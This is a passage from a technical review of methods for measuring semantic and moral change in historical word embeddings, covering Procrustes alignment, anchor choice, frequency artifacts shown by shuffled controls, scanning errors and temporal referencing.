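Q does not change lengths, so the first two sums are the same whatever Q is. The distance is therefore smallest when the last sum, Σ y_i · Qx_i, is largest. This sum equals the trace of QXYᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries).

The next step is to decompose the matrix YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ. (These are new matrices, unrelated to the ones used to compress the table.) Then XYᵀ = VΣUᵀ. A trace does not change when the last factor moves to the front, so

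tr(QVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀQVΣ) = Σ z_kk σ_k

where σ_k are the singular values and z_kk are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀQV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, which makes it orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. Since the singular values are never negative, the sum is largest when every z_kk equals 1. Z is then the identity matrix, and the solution is

Q = UVᵀ

In the example, YXᵀ has rows (−0.48, −0.36) and (1.64, 0.48), and its singular values are 1.8 and 0.2. The columns of U are (−1, 3) and (−3, −1), and those of V are (3, 1) and (−1, 3), all divided by √10. Multiplying U by Vᵀ gives a Q with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. This rotation moves "slavery" from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and "cruelty" from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), which are their positions in the second run, so the apparent change of meaning disappears.

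With real decades, even the best rotation leaves each word some distance from its counterpart. Researchers treat this displacement, usually measured as one minus the cosine similarity, as the amount by which the word changed. Some of it is error, because no rotation can perfectly reconcile spaces that were trained independently, as Agrawal (2026) points out in *A Computational Approach to Measuring Semantic Change in Sanskrit Literature*. To estimate the error, *AETAS*, the study of London court records, split the texts of each period randomly in half, trained vectors on each half and aligned the two. Any displacement between the halves comes from sampling and alignment, so the study averaged this displacement across the two periods and subtracted it from the displacement between the periods.

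### Which moral scores depend on the rotation

A moral score computed within one decade does not depend on the rotation. Rotating the decade's vectors by Q also rotates the averages of the virtue and vice words, and therefore the axis a between them. The projection of a word's vector w onto the axis is unchanged, because (Qw) · (Qa) = w · a. A researcher can therefore build the axis separately in each decade, score "slavery" on it, and plot the scores over time without aligning the decades' vectors. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses this property by computing how strongly words for home, work and politics are associated with each gender within each year's vectors before comparing the years.

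Alignment matters when a calculation combines vectors from different decades. For example, researchers might measure how far "slavery" moved between the 1850s and the 1950s, or score its 1850s vector on a moral axis from the 1990s. Any error in the rotation directly affects these results.

Researchers still have reason to carry an axis across decades, because an axis rebuilt every decade changes along with its seed words. *AETAS* tried both approaches with an axis from punitive words such as "execution" and "hanging" to merciful ones such as "pity" and "clemency". Scores from axes built separately in each period had a rank correlation of 0.77 with scores from a single axis of the 1900s carried back by alignment. This agreement is good enough to trust a broad trend that appears with both methods, but individual words may still score differently. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social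 Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026) tests directly for changes in an axis's direction by comparing each year's axis with one from the whole period. The direction was steadier for some psychological constructs than for others, although the rank order among the words that define the axes was consistently stable after 2016.

A more basic limitation of displacement as a moral measure is that it shows how far a word moved, but not whether it moved towards praise or blame. It also doesn't separate changes in what a word refers to from changes in what people associate with it, as *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use* acknowledges about its own measure. "Woman" has meant an adult female human being for the past two centuries, but displacement counts its meaning as changed because its vector moved as women's status rose and writers began to connect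 them with traits once thought to belong only to men.

### When the anchor words move

The words used to determine the rotation are called anchors or landmarks. Hamilton and colleagues used the whole shared vocabulary, which works if most words kept the same positions relative to one another. Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues had stated this assumption explicitly in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) for an earlier method, which fitted a separate transformation for each word using its nearest neighbours.

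Fitting the rotation to words that have changed meaning distorts how far each word appears to move. Suppose both decades already share the same coordinates, and the rotation is fitted to just two words, "slavery", which stays in place, and "cruelty", which moves 40 degrees further away from it. The best-fitting rotation is 20 degrees, so each word appears to have moved by 20 degrees. Using more stable words to fit the rotation reduces the error. With nine unmoved words for each one that moved, the rotation is off by about 4 degrees, and the moved word appears to have moved about 36 degrees instead of 40.

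Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, say the alignment has a "self-contradicting objective" because it tries to bring every word close to its counterpart, including the words whose movement it should reveal. Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019), in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, showed how sensitive the alignment is to mismatched pairs. They turned nine random points by a known rotation and added a tenth pair of unrelated points. The added pair pulled all ten points away from their correct positions.

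Their solution treats each pair as either aligned or noise. The program finds the best rotation, marks the pairs that fit it badly as noise, finds a new rotation from the remaining pairs, and repeats this until the share of noise settles. Applied to Hamilton and colleagues' vectors for the 1900s and 1990s, it marked 45.5 per cent of the pairs as noise. Only 121 noisy words were left once the researchers removed infrequent ones, so the percentage does not mean that nearly half of English changed its meaning. The new rotation also gave better matches for words that did not change, such as the modern words "car" and "driver", which it matched to themselves in the 1900s, while the ordinary rotation matched them to "cab" and "stepped".

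For "gay", the nearest match changed from "society" to "gay". This doesn't show that the word's meaning was stable, because a nearest match can only be a word that appeared often enough in the earlier decade to have a usable vector. Lubin and colleagues explain that "homosexual" and "lesbian" had no usable vectors in the 1900s, so the old "gay" was the best candidate left.

Using fewer anchors may help, depending on the texts. *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) varied the number of anchors while classifying words as changed or unchanged. For German and Swedish, where most of the test words had not changed, accuracy rose with more anchors. For English and Latin, which had more changed words, accuracy peaked before all shared words were used as anchors, then fell.

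Any choice of anchor words, however, depends on an assumption about which words are stable. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) used the 1,000 most frequent words, citing Hamilton and colleagues' proposed law that frequent words change more slowly. Later tests with shuffled texts called that law into question. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) trained a program to choose the anchors, and in its example the unchanged words "bag" and "risk" stayed close to their earlier positions while "bit" moved away. *AETAS* realigned its court records using the 1,000 words that had moved least, and the ranking of the words it studied stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.83. This is mildly reassuring, but the study picked those words after a first alignment, so an error in that alignment could have influenced the choice.

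Moral words are too small a part of the vocabulary to disturb the rotation much. A change in the mix of books is a bigger risk. When scientific writing takes up more of a corpus, thousands of words get new neighbours at the same time. The rotation can partly compensate for their movement, which makes words that stayed in place appear to have moved.

The result can also vary between training runs on the same texts. Gonen and colleagues retrained their vectors and counted how many words appeared on the lists of most-changed words from both runs. They compared aligned vectors with a method that uses no rotation and instead counts how many of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours two corpora share. The lists from aligned vectors overlapped less, at every list length and in all the corpora they compared. *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis*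 (2022) likewise found Procrustes less stable than another method when it repeated a comparison of the 1990s and 2010s ten times.

A stable list can still be wrong. Human annotators rated how much 19 German words had changed over time, and aligned vectors correlated with their ratings at 0.81, while shared neighbours correlated at only 0.59. On a similar set for differences between general and specialised language, shared neighbours did slightly better, at 0.86 compared with 0.80 for aligned vectors. Both sets are too small to show which method is better. The choice matters less when comparing whole corpora. Yin, Sachidananda and Prabhakar (2018), in *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation*, proved that if word vectors point evenly in all directions, comparing all the similarities within each corpus gives the same total difference as alignment, to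 within a factor of √2.

### Tests on known and newly found changes

Hamilton and colleagues tested their vectors on 28 shifts that dictionaries and earlier studies had documented. For example, "awful" should move towards "disgusting" and away from "majestic", and "broadcast" should move towards "radio" and away from "seed". For each pair of words, they computed the similarity in every decade and correlated it with time. They counted a shift as correct if the correlation had the right sign, and as significant if a trend that strong would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

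| Method | Google Books: right direction | Google Books: significant | COHA: right direction | COHA: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 77.1% | 51.9% | 85.7% | 52.4% |
| SVD | 92.6% | 81.5% | 95.8% | 62.5% |
| Skip-gram | 100% | 88.9% | 87.5% | 50.0% |

Skip-gram did best with Google Books and SVD with the much smaller COHA. These are corrected figures, lower overall than those first published. The earlier version used stricter frequency limits, counted pairs with fewer than five data points, and gave the wrong starting date for the shift in "gay". Some pairs had too little data to include. The skip-gram percentages are consistent with 27 usable pairs in Google Books and 24 in COHA. That would mean skip-gram got 21 directions right in COHA, 12 of them significant. Finding no significant moral trend in COHA is therefore only weak evidence that nothing changed.

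The test does not check the rotation, because it compares words only within a decade. It supports moral scores computed within a single decade, but not measures of displacement or an axis carried between periods. It is also easier than most historical work, since the researchers knew in advance which words to look at and what to expect.

Agrawal obtained a similar result for Sanskrit, with only 2.7 million words of text. For each of 21 documented shifts, he chose words representing the old and the new sense and computed

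Δ = [c_new − c_old] at the end − [c_new − c_old] at the start

where c is the word's similarity to the average vector of each group. Δ was positive, as it should be, for 19 of the 21 words. One of them was "asura", a title for the greatest gods in the early hymns that later meant a demon. Its nearest neighbours include "great" and "of the gods" in the oldest period and "demon" and "serpent" in the epics. As a control, Agrawal tested "deva", which kept its meaning of "god", with the same comparison words, and it moved slightly the other way. The vectors thus recovered a fall from reverence to horror. They could not show whether people had come to condemn the same beings or had begun to use the name for different ones.

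Hamilton and colleagues' other test did use the rotation. For each method, they listed the ten English words whose vectors moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, then checked dictionaries and earlier research to judge whether each word's meaning had really changed. They used only Google's fiction, because scientific terms dominated the list for the full collection. They judged 70 per cent of the changes on the skip-gram list genuine, compared with 40 per cent for SVD and 10 per cent for PPMI. The skip-gram list included "gay" and "wanting", which once mainly meant "lacking" and now mainly expresses desire. It also included "romance", but only because some scanned novels had advertisements on their covers.

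Each word counts for ten percentage points, and the judges were the researchers who had built the vectors, so the exact percentages mean little. The categories they assigned to the words are more informative. They classed "male", from the SVD list, as a borderline case because its meaning had not changed but it had become common in discussions of gender equality. A linguist looking for new meanings would consider this close to a false alarm, but a historian of morality would find it one of the most interesting words on the list, since people were using the same word for the same thing while arguing about it in new ways. A method that is good at finding new meanings may therefore be poorly suited to finding moral change.

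### Global and local measures of change

*Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, the same researchers' other paper of 2016, gives formulas for the two measures with which they tried to sort changes by cause. The global measure is the usual displacement of a word's aligned vector between one decade and the next:

d_G = 1 − cos(w⁽ᵗ⁾, w⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

For the local measure, they took the word's 25 nearest neighbours in each of the two decades and combined the two lists. They then computed the word's similarity to every neighbour j on the combined list, separately for each decade, and compared the two resulting rows of numbers:

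s⁽ᵗ⁾(j) = cos(w⁽ᵗ⁾, w_j⁽ᵗ⁾)

d_L = 1 − cos(s⁽ᵗ⁾, s⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

The local measure needs no rotation, because each row contains only similarities from a single decade. But it can miss a movement that the global measure detects. If "slavery" and all its neighbours moved together, their similarities to one another would stay the same and d_L would be zero.

Hamilton and colleagues compared nouns with verbs because no large list of words with known causes of change existed. Earlier linguistic research suggested that nouns more often change for cultural reasons, such as new technology, while verbs more often change through regular processes within the language. They fitted regressions to English, French and German data, controlling for word frequency and decade. In every dataset, nouns changed more relative to verbs by the local measure than by the global one. The pattern held when they grouped adjectives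 and adverbs with the verbs.

They also compared six words between the 1850s and the 1990s. "Actually", "must" and "promise", which had changed through regular linguistic processes, showed more change on the global measure. "Actually" went from stating facts ("dinners which you have actually eaten") to expressing attitudes ("I actually agree"). "Gay", "virus" and "cell", whose changes had cultural causes, showed more change on the local measure.

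This is suggestive evidence for the distinction, but part of speech is only a rough substitute for cause, and the researchers picked the six words because their histories were well known. *Tracing cultural diachronic semantic shifts in Russian using word embeddings* (2019) found that global measures always did better than local ones at detecting cultural shifts in Russian, the opposite of what one would expect. Its local measures compared lists of neighbours in other ways, so the result does not refute the English one, but it makes the link between local measures and cultural causes less secure.

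A cultural shift in this sense need not be a moral change, as the example of "cell" showed. "Virus" came to refer to computer programs without anyone having to revise a moral judgment. For "gay", the local measure combines the change in what the word refers to and the change in attitudes in one number.

The similarity between a word's aligned vectors from two periods cannot distinguish moral change from a change in the word's meaning. Suppose writers in both periods use "slavery" for the same institution, but discuss it first mainly as property and later mainly as cruelty, while "cell" comes to refer mainly to a telephone. Both words could have the same similarity between periods.

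| Word | Two neighbours | Early similarities | Late similarities | d_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slavery" | "property", "cruelty" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| "cell" | "prison", "phone" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.53 |

The two scores are identical, but only the change in "slavery" suggests a change in moral judgment. To see the difference, a researcher has to check which neighbours changed, then read enough sentences containing the word to find out whether it still named the same thing.

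## False change found by shuffling the texts

A word's vector can move between two decades even if nothing about the word has changed. The size of this problem became clear in a dispute over two laws that Hamilton and colleagues proposed from their aligned vectors. The law of conformity states that frequent words change more slowly. The law of innovation states that, among equally frequent words, those with many senses change faster. As a formula:

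Δ ∝ f^a × d^b

Δ is the displacement of a word's vector from one decade to the next, f is the word's frequency, and d measures how many senses it has. Across four languages, the value of a was between −1.24 and −0.30, and the value of b was between 0.08 and 0.53.

Dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has, so the researchers instead measured the variety of the words that occur near it. "Postage" scores low because the words near it, such as "mail" and "letter", also occur near each other. "Yet" and "always" score high because the words near them rarely occur near each other.

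Anyone who compares how far moral words have moved needs to know whether these laws hold. If "usury" moved further than "theft", the reason might be that attitudes to usury changed more, that rare words really change faster, or that the method exaggerates the movement of rare words.

### A corpus in which nothing changed

Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the laws on text that could not contain real change. They took five-word phrases from Google's English fiction, 10 million for each year from 1900 to 1999, and grouped them by decade. For one control, they shuffled the phrases randomly across decades, so that each "decade" contained text from the whole century. For another, they drew 30 random samples of 10 million phrases from 1999 alone.

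A genuine law should appear in the real decades and disappear, or at least weaken, in the controls. The law of conformity barely weakened. The correlation between a word's frequency and its change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. In a regression, frequency explained 67 per cent of the variation in change scores in the real corpus and 56 per cent in the shuffled one. Adding a word's number of senses raised these figures only to 68 and 60 per cent.

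Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that a word's frequency probably affects how fast its meaning changes, but much less than Hamilton's team had claimed, and that its number of senses adds almost nothing. They also tested a law that Dubossarsky had helped to propose in 2015, that typical members of a category change less than untypical ones, and found the effect much weaker than he had reported.

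In the samples from 1999, the false correlation between frequency and change depended on how the word vectors were built. It was −0.915 with raw counts and −0.295 with PPMI, which compares the counts with those expected by chance. Compression by SVD, which distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones, strengthened it again to −0.793.

Hamilton's team had expected trouble with SVD. They based their laws on skip-gram vectors and started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. They thought starting that way might produce the opposite bias, because training adjusts frequent words more often and can move them further from where they started. The regressions in *Outta Control* used SVD and PPMI, so they do not directly refute the skip-gram result, but *Outta Control* did find a similar correlation with skip-gram in the samples from 1999.

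### Why a rare word moves away from itself

Suppose that writers in every decade mention "usury" next to "sin" half the time and next to "law" the other half. If the texts from each decade contain the word only four times, the counts could easily be (3, 1) in one decade and (1, 3) in the next. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 6/10, so the word has moved by 0.4. With 400 occurrences, equally ordinary luck would give (210, 190) and (190, 210), and the word would move by only 0.005. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives these expected distances:

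| Occurrences in each decade | Expected distance of the word from itself |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that this holds in general for count vectors. Let x and y be vectors for the same word from two independent samples of the same kind of text, both scaled to length 1. Then

|x − y|² = 2 − 2 x · y

which is twice the cosine distance. Since x and y vary independently around the same average, the expected value of |x − y|² is also twice the sum of the variances of the entries of x. Therefore

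E[1 − cos(x, y)] = Σ Var(x_i)

The expected distance equals the sampling noise, and this part of the proof applies to any kind of word vector. For counts, the noise is smaller for more frequent words. If a fraction p of a word's neighbours are "sin", the fraction in a sample of n neighbours has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The researchers also showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the expected distance grows with the number of senses, because the same number of occurrences must cover more kinds of neighbour. Both laws can therefore appear in texts where no word has changed.

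In *Semantic change at large*, the thesis that includes this work, Dubossarsky (2018) adds that most studies relied on cosine distance to measure semantic change, although nobody had tested whether it does so accurately.

Frequency also affects vectors learned by prediction. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) varied the frequency of words without changing their meaning. In a Wikipedia corpus of 482 million words, they replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with an invented version, using SQUAD_1 about half the time, SQUAD_2 a quarter of the time, and so on. All the versions of a word had roughly the same neighbours. Wilson and Schakel then trained vectors with a form of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. The direction of the vectors shifted steadily with frequency, so SQUAD_1 was less similar to a much rarer version than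 to SQUAD_2. More frequent versions also had longer vectors.

A vector's length affects moral scores that project the vector onto an axis without first dividing by that length. Suppose a practice becomes widely discussed, and the higher frequency of its name makes the word's vector 50 per cent longer. A score of −0.20 would become −0.30, and writers would seem to have grown more hostile. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but not the change in direction.

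### Frequency in scores for good and bad

A common way to score a word is to subtract its average similarity to one list of seed words from its average similarity to another. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested a score of this kind that compares words for women with words for men. They shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia at random, a harsher control than mixing texts across decades because it preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. Frequent words still scored as "male" with both skip-gram and GloVe. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) also found that, in a shuffled Wikipedia, similarities between words depended on their frequencies.

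Valentini and colleagues suggest that the score picks up the difference in frequency between the seed lists, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. They expect the same problem with any two lists that differ in frequency, which would include lists of virtues and vices. They also tried a score based directly on counts:

log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

This measure compares how likely word x is to occur near the words in seed list A and near those in seed list B. Its scores leaned slightly towards "male" at all frequencies of x but did not clearly depend on frequency. However, the measure is noisy for rare words, and it misses associations with synonyms that aren't on the lists, so the lists may need to be longer.

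Scores for pleasantness have a similar weakness. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained vectors on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how much more closely typically white names were associated with pleasant words than typically Black names were. These bias scores correlated at 0.23 with scores on a psychological test of implicit bias in the same areas. When the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The same happened with all four of their other measures, such as residential segregation. Positive words are more common than negative ones, and frequent words tend to have vectors close to those of positive words, while rare words tend to have vectors close to those of negative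 ones. Black names were rarer where fewer Black people lived, so they scored worse there.

This study compared places, but the same artifact could affect comparisons over time. A campaign against vivisection would make the word more common and could push its vector towards the positive words, just as more writers were condemning the practice. This could hide part of the condemnation or even reverse the measured trend. If people stopped mentioning a practice because they had become indifferent to it, the artifact could make them appear to disapprove of it.

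### Averaging many runs

In his Heidelberg physics thesis, *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) defended the law of conformity. He argued that much of the false change comes from random variation in training, and that averaging can remove it. He trained vectors 32 times for each of 20 decades of COHA, aligned the runs by rotation and averaged them. For the control, he pooled the texts from all decades, divided them randomly into 20 batches and did the same. The table gives the share of the variation in change scores that frequency explained.

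| Method | Runs averaged | Real decades | Random batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 1 | 30% | 7% |
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 32 | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 1 | 61% | 45% |
| GloVe | 32 | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| fastText | 32 | 35% | 8% |

FastText is a relative of word2vec that also uses the letter sequences inside words. Averaging increased the difference between the real corpus and the control with all three methods, but with word2vec most of the difference was already there after a single run. Rettenmeier's disagreement with Dubossarsky's team may therefore be due as much to the choice of corpus and vectors as to averaging. He also left out words that occurred fewer than 500 times in either of the decades he compared, which excludes the noisiest cases.

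His result makes a moderate version of the law plausible for American English, but it does not show that rare words changed meaning faster. Mixing texts from different decades removes differences in genre and subject as well as meaning, and rare words may just be more sensitive to which books a decade contains. Asztalos, Palla and Czégel (2022), in *Subdiffusive Semantic Evolution in Indo-European Languages*, still described the validity of both laws as debated, and they used averaged runs and randomised comparisons.

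Averaging runs on the same texts also cannot show how much a result depends on those texts. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) tested this with six corpora and four methods. For each combination, they trained 50 models on identical texts, 50 on the same documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples, which are random selections that repeat some documents and omit others. Changing the order made little difference, but word similarities varied considerably more when the selection of documents changed. The variation was greater in small corpora and when the documents were long.

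One of Antoniak and Mimno's examples is "abortion" in the decisions of an American federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In one run, the word's nearest neighbours concerned dates, viability and surgery. On a different bootstrap sample, they concerned jails, visits and pain, and on another, family members and parts of the body. A historian who saw only one of these lists could write a convincing account of how judges thought about abortion, and the next run might support a different one. They recommend averaging over about 20 bootstrap samples.

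### Misread and reprinted texts

Scanning errors can also create false moral change. *Contextualized Word Vector-based Methods for Discovering Semantic Differences* (2023) compared English texts from the 1800s and the 2000s. "Whore" was among the words that differed most, but its typical occurrence in the older texts was a misreading of "where". In such a corpus, a moral score for "whore" would start too close to neutral and fall as scanning errors became rarer, making it look as if people had begun to condemn prostitution more harshly.

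Errors can also hide occurrences of a word. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) gives the example of "slove" for "slave" in nineteenth-century American newspapers. A program treats "slove" as a separate word, so "slave" appears rarer than it was and its vector becomes noisier. The researchers looked for such variants with fastText, which gives similar vectors to words with similar spellings, and then had people check the candidates. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) examined racial and gender bias in colonial Caribbean newspapers and found a trade-off between how well vectors suited the noisy text and how stable they were.

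Older Dutch newspapers contain many more errors than recent ones, according to *Tracking the Consumption Junction* (2019). Its researchers therefore used only twentieth-century newspapers. The library had no suitable figures on text quality, so they had to assume the remaining errors were evenly spread.

Typing texts by hand avoids misread letters, but the texts can still contain other errors. In the hand-typed abolitionist newspapers that *Abolitionist Networks* (2021) examines, later processing had removed spaces between words. The newspapers also reprinted one another's articles word for word, and the researchers removed these copies because duplicates could produce false changes in meaning. If many newspapers reprinted the same antislavery speech in one year, its phrasing would be counted many times, and one speaker's view of slavery could be mistaken for a general change in opinion.

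### "Transportation" at the Old Bailey

*AETAS* shows that such checks can disagree. Its court records are hand-transcribed proceedings of London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. "Transportation" was the court's word for deporting convicts overseas. Between the 1750s and the 1850s, as this punishment was coming to an end, the word's vector moved by 0.533. The baseline from split halves of the same period was 0.060, which leaves a net movement of 0.473. Among the words the study followed, only "justice" had a larger net movement.

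*AETAS* also shuffled texts across periods and found that none of the words it tested moved significantly more than they did in the shuffled texts. The real movement of "transportation", for example, was only 0.55 standard deviations above the average for the shuffled versions. The study treats this as a conservative check rather than a formal test, but the result means that a low split-half baseline is not enough to establish a change.

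Another model started each period's training from the previous period's vectors. The study ran it three times with different random starting numbers, and the runs agreed closely. In these runs, "transportation" moved by only 0.14, while "justice" moved by 0.40, probably because "transportation" fell from 2,283 occurrences in the 1750s to 62 in the 1850s. A rare word gets few adjustments when training continues from earlier vectors, so it tends to stay where it was. Training each period separately instead gives a rare word a noisy vector that tends to land far from its earlier position. Agreement between runs therefore shows only that a method is consistent, and both methods can be consistently wrong about a rare word.

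It is also unclear what the movement means. The study attributes it to the disappearance of the penal sense, but the few remaining uses seem to have referred to the same punishment. Words about punishment occurred near 7 per cent of the uses in the 1750s and 73 per cent in the 1850s, while words about moving goods were almost absent in both periods. The simplest explanation is that the court mentioned transportation less often and in different contexts, which need not involve a new meaning or a new moral judgment.

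The study's most useful check on its moral scores was to replace the seed words that defined its axis from punishment to mercy with random words of the same frequencies. Compared with their scores on these random axes, most of the words it followed did not score unusually high or low on the real axis in the 1900s. "Charity" was an exception, since only about one random axis in 200 gave it as high a score. Its position near the words for mercy is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a slight lean of "justice" towards punishment could easily be.

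### Controls for a moral time series

A study that tracks a word's moral score over time should also report that score for a shuffled control. A flat curve in the control does not rule out every artifact, because shuffling evens out the word's frequency and spreads scanning errors across all periods. This removes these possible causes of a false trend along with the real changes. To test the effect of frequency, researchers need to draw the same number of the word's occurrences from each decade, or scramble the words within each decade while keeping their frequencies.

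| Control | False trend it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Mix texts across decades | noise from sampling and training |
| Use equal numbers of occurrences per decade | a trend due to the word becoming more or less common |
| Scramble the words within each decade | a trend due to the frequencies of the word and the seed words |
| Average about 20 bootstrap samples of whole documents | dependence on a few texts |
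| Replace the seed words with random words of equal frequency | a score that almost any axis would give |
| Read a sample of occurrences from each decade | scanning errors and reprints |

Each decade's score should appear with an error range and the number of occurrences. Retraining on many bootstrap samples takes a lot of computing time. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) offers standard errors for GloVe vectors without retraining, but they measure something different from the bootstrap. If a word is very common in a few documents and absent from the rest, its GloVe standard error may be small, while the bootstrap correctly shows that the result depends on those documents.

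A study that also interprets a word's nearest neighbours should report how much the lists overlap between runs. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures this as the percentage of the ten nearest neighbours that two runs share. For "abortion" in the Ninth Circuit's decisions, readers could have seen from that percentage that they shouldn't base an argument on any one list.

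## Training all periods in one space

Rotation adds errors because two separately trained spaces never fit together exactly. Several methods avoid rotation by learning the vectors for all periods in one space. This matters most when researchers compare a word's vectors from different decades or apply one moral axis to several decades, since a score computed within a single decade doesn't depend on rotation. Training in one space also pools the text of all periods, which can help when each decade contains little text.

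### Renaming the word under study

The simplest of these methods is temporal referencing. To study "slavery", a researcher takes four steps:

1. Join the texts of all decades into one corpus.
2. Wherever the program is learning the vector for "slavery", replace the word with a version for its decade, such as slavery_1850 or slavery_1950.
3. Wherever "slavery" serves as a neighbour of another word, leave it as it is, and leave all other words unchanged too.
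4. Train one set of vectors on the whole corpus.

Suppose "slavery" occurs near "cruelty" in a book from 1850 and in another from 1950. The program trains on the pairs (slavery_1850, cruelty) and (slavery_1950, cruelty). For each pair, skip-gram training raises the product w · c, where w is the vector for the dated word and c is the vector for "cruelty" as a neighbour. Both pairs use the same c. Rotating the vectors of only one decade would change their products with c, so the decades can't end up rotated relative to each other, and the researcher can compare slavery_1850 with slavery_1950 directly.

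Each word that the researcher doesn't rename gets a single vector that averages its use over the whole corpus. The vector for a renamed token such as slavery_1950 is still based only on the word's occurrences in the 1950s, so vectors for rare words remain noisy.

In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) compared this method with alignment, using COHA from the 1920s to the 1970s and a shuffled control. For each method, they subtracted the average distance that words moved between decades in the shuffled corpus from the average in the real one. A larger gap means that more of the movement comes from real differences between decades.

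| Vectors | Gap with separate decades, aligned | Gap with temporal referencing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| PPMI | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.005 |

PPMI vectors need no rotation, so their small gain must come from pooling the data on context words. Skip-gram vectors gain much more, and the researchers attribute the extra gain to avoiding the rotation. This is plausible but assumes that pooling helps both kinds of vector about equally. The researchers also call the gap "true semantic change", but, as with any shuffled control, the gap also includes differences in subject and attitude.

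The nearest neighbours also became easier to interpret. With aligned vectors, the neighbours of "computer" in the 1920s included "suture" and "spartacus", and the lists for the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s shared no words. With temporal referencing, the nearest neighbour of each pre-1950 version of "computer" was another early version, and the lists changed completely between the 1940s and the 1950s, after the invention of the digital computer.

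### Injecting a new sense

A stricter test needs words whose history is certain, so Dubossarsky and colleagues simulated changes in meaning. They shuffled recent American English text and divided it into seven artificial periods. They then chose 356 pairs of words, each with a recipient and a donor. In the first period, the recipient appeared only in its own sentences. Over the next four steps, they added the donor's sentences a quarter at a time, replacing the donor with the recipient. The two words were related in meaning in 196 pairs, such as "maker" and "creator", and unrelated in the other 160, such as "shoulders" and "horde".

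This procedure roughly doubles the recipient word's frequency, which improves its vector even if the word gains no new sense. The researchers therefore ran a control for each recipient, adding more of the word's own sentences at the same rate.

They measured how far each word moved between successive periods, which gave six distances per word. They classified a word as changed if its largest distance fell on one of the four steps with added sentences, and as stable otherwise. A method that placed the largest distance at random would therefore correctly classify about two thirds of the changed words and one third of the controls.

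| Words | Aligned skip-gram | Skip-gram with temporal referencing | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sense, unrelated | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| New sense, related | 78% | 78% | 67% |
| Control, no new sense | 37% | 57% | 33% |
| Average of changed and control words | 59% | 70% | 50% |

Temporal referencing was no better than alignment at finding related senses, which are closer to how words usually change. Its advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms among the controls, where aligned vectors did little better than chance. PPMI vectors averaged 65 per cent with alignment and 66 per cent with temporal referencing.

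Temporal referencing's success on the control words should be read with caution, because it partly reflects a frequency effect rather than an ability to detect stable meaning. As these words became more frequent, their vectors became less noisy and the distances between periods declined. The largest distance therefore tended to fall on the first step, which counted as correct. In the models that needed alignment, alignment noise hid this decline.

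The third test used a hand-made list of 13 words that had changed and 19 that had not. The changed words moved 50 per cent further than the stable ones with temporal referencing, compared with 38 per cent with aligned skip-gram. With PPMI, alignment did slightly better, at 20 per cent compared with 17. The list is short and its dates are imprecise. For example, the change in "gay" is dated to 1985, after the end of the texts.

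Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019) found the opposite ranking in *A Wind of Change*, using real changes in 22 German words. Annotators had judged how closely 1,320 pairs of uses from 1750–1799 and 1850–1899 were related. The researchers tested word injection, a method similar to temporal referencing that renames the target in only one of the two corpora before training on both. Averaged over many settings, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.47, compared with 0.62 for aligned vectors. On a second set, comparing general German with cookery texts, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.59.

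The two studies used different tasks. Schlechtweg's group ranked words by how much they had changed, while most of the gain in the injection test came from recognising words that had not changed. Researchers studying moral change usually want to know whether one chosen word changed at all, so false alarms matter more than the ranking. But the evidence on false alarms comes mainly from artificial changes, and the German ratings are a good reason to run both methods before relying on either.

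### Tying each period to the one before

An older way to link periods is to start each period's training from the previous period's vectors. Schlechtweg and colleagues found that distances from this method barely correlated with the human ratings (−0.02 for the historical words and 0.08 for the cookery words). They suspect that the method exaggerates the movement of words that are frequent in the later texts. Hamilton's team had also thought this bias possible.

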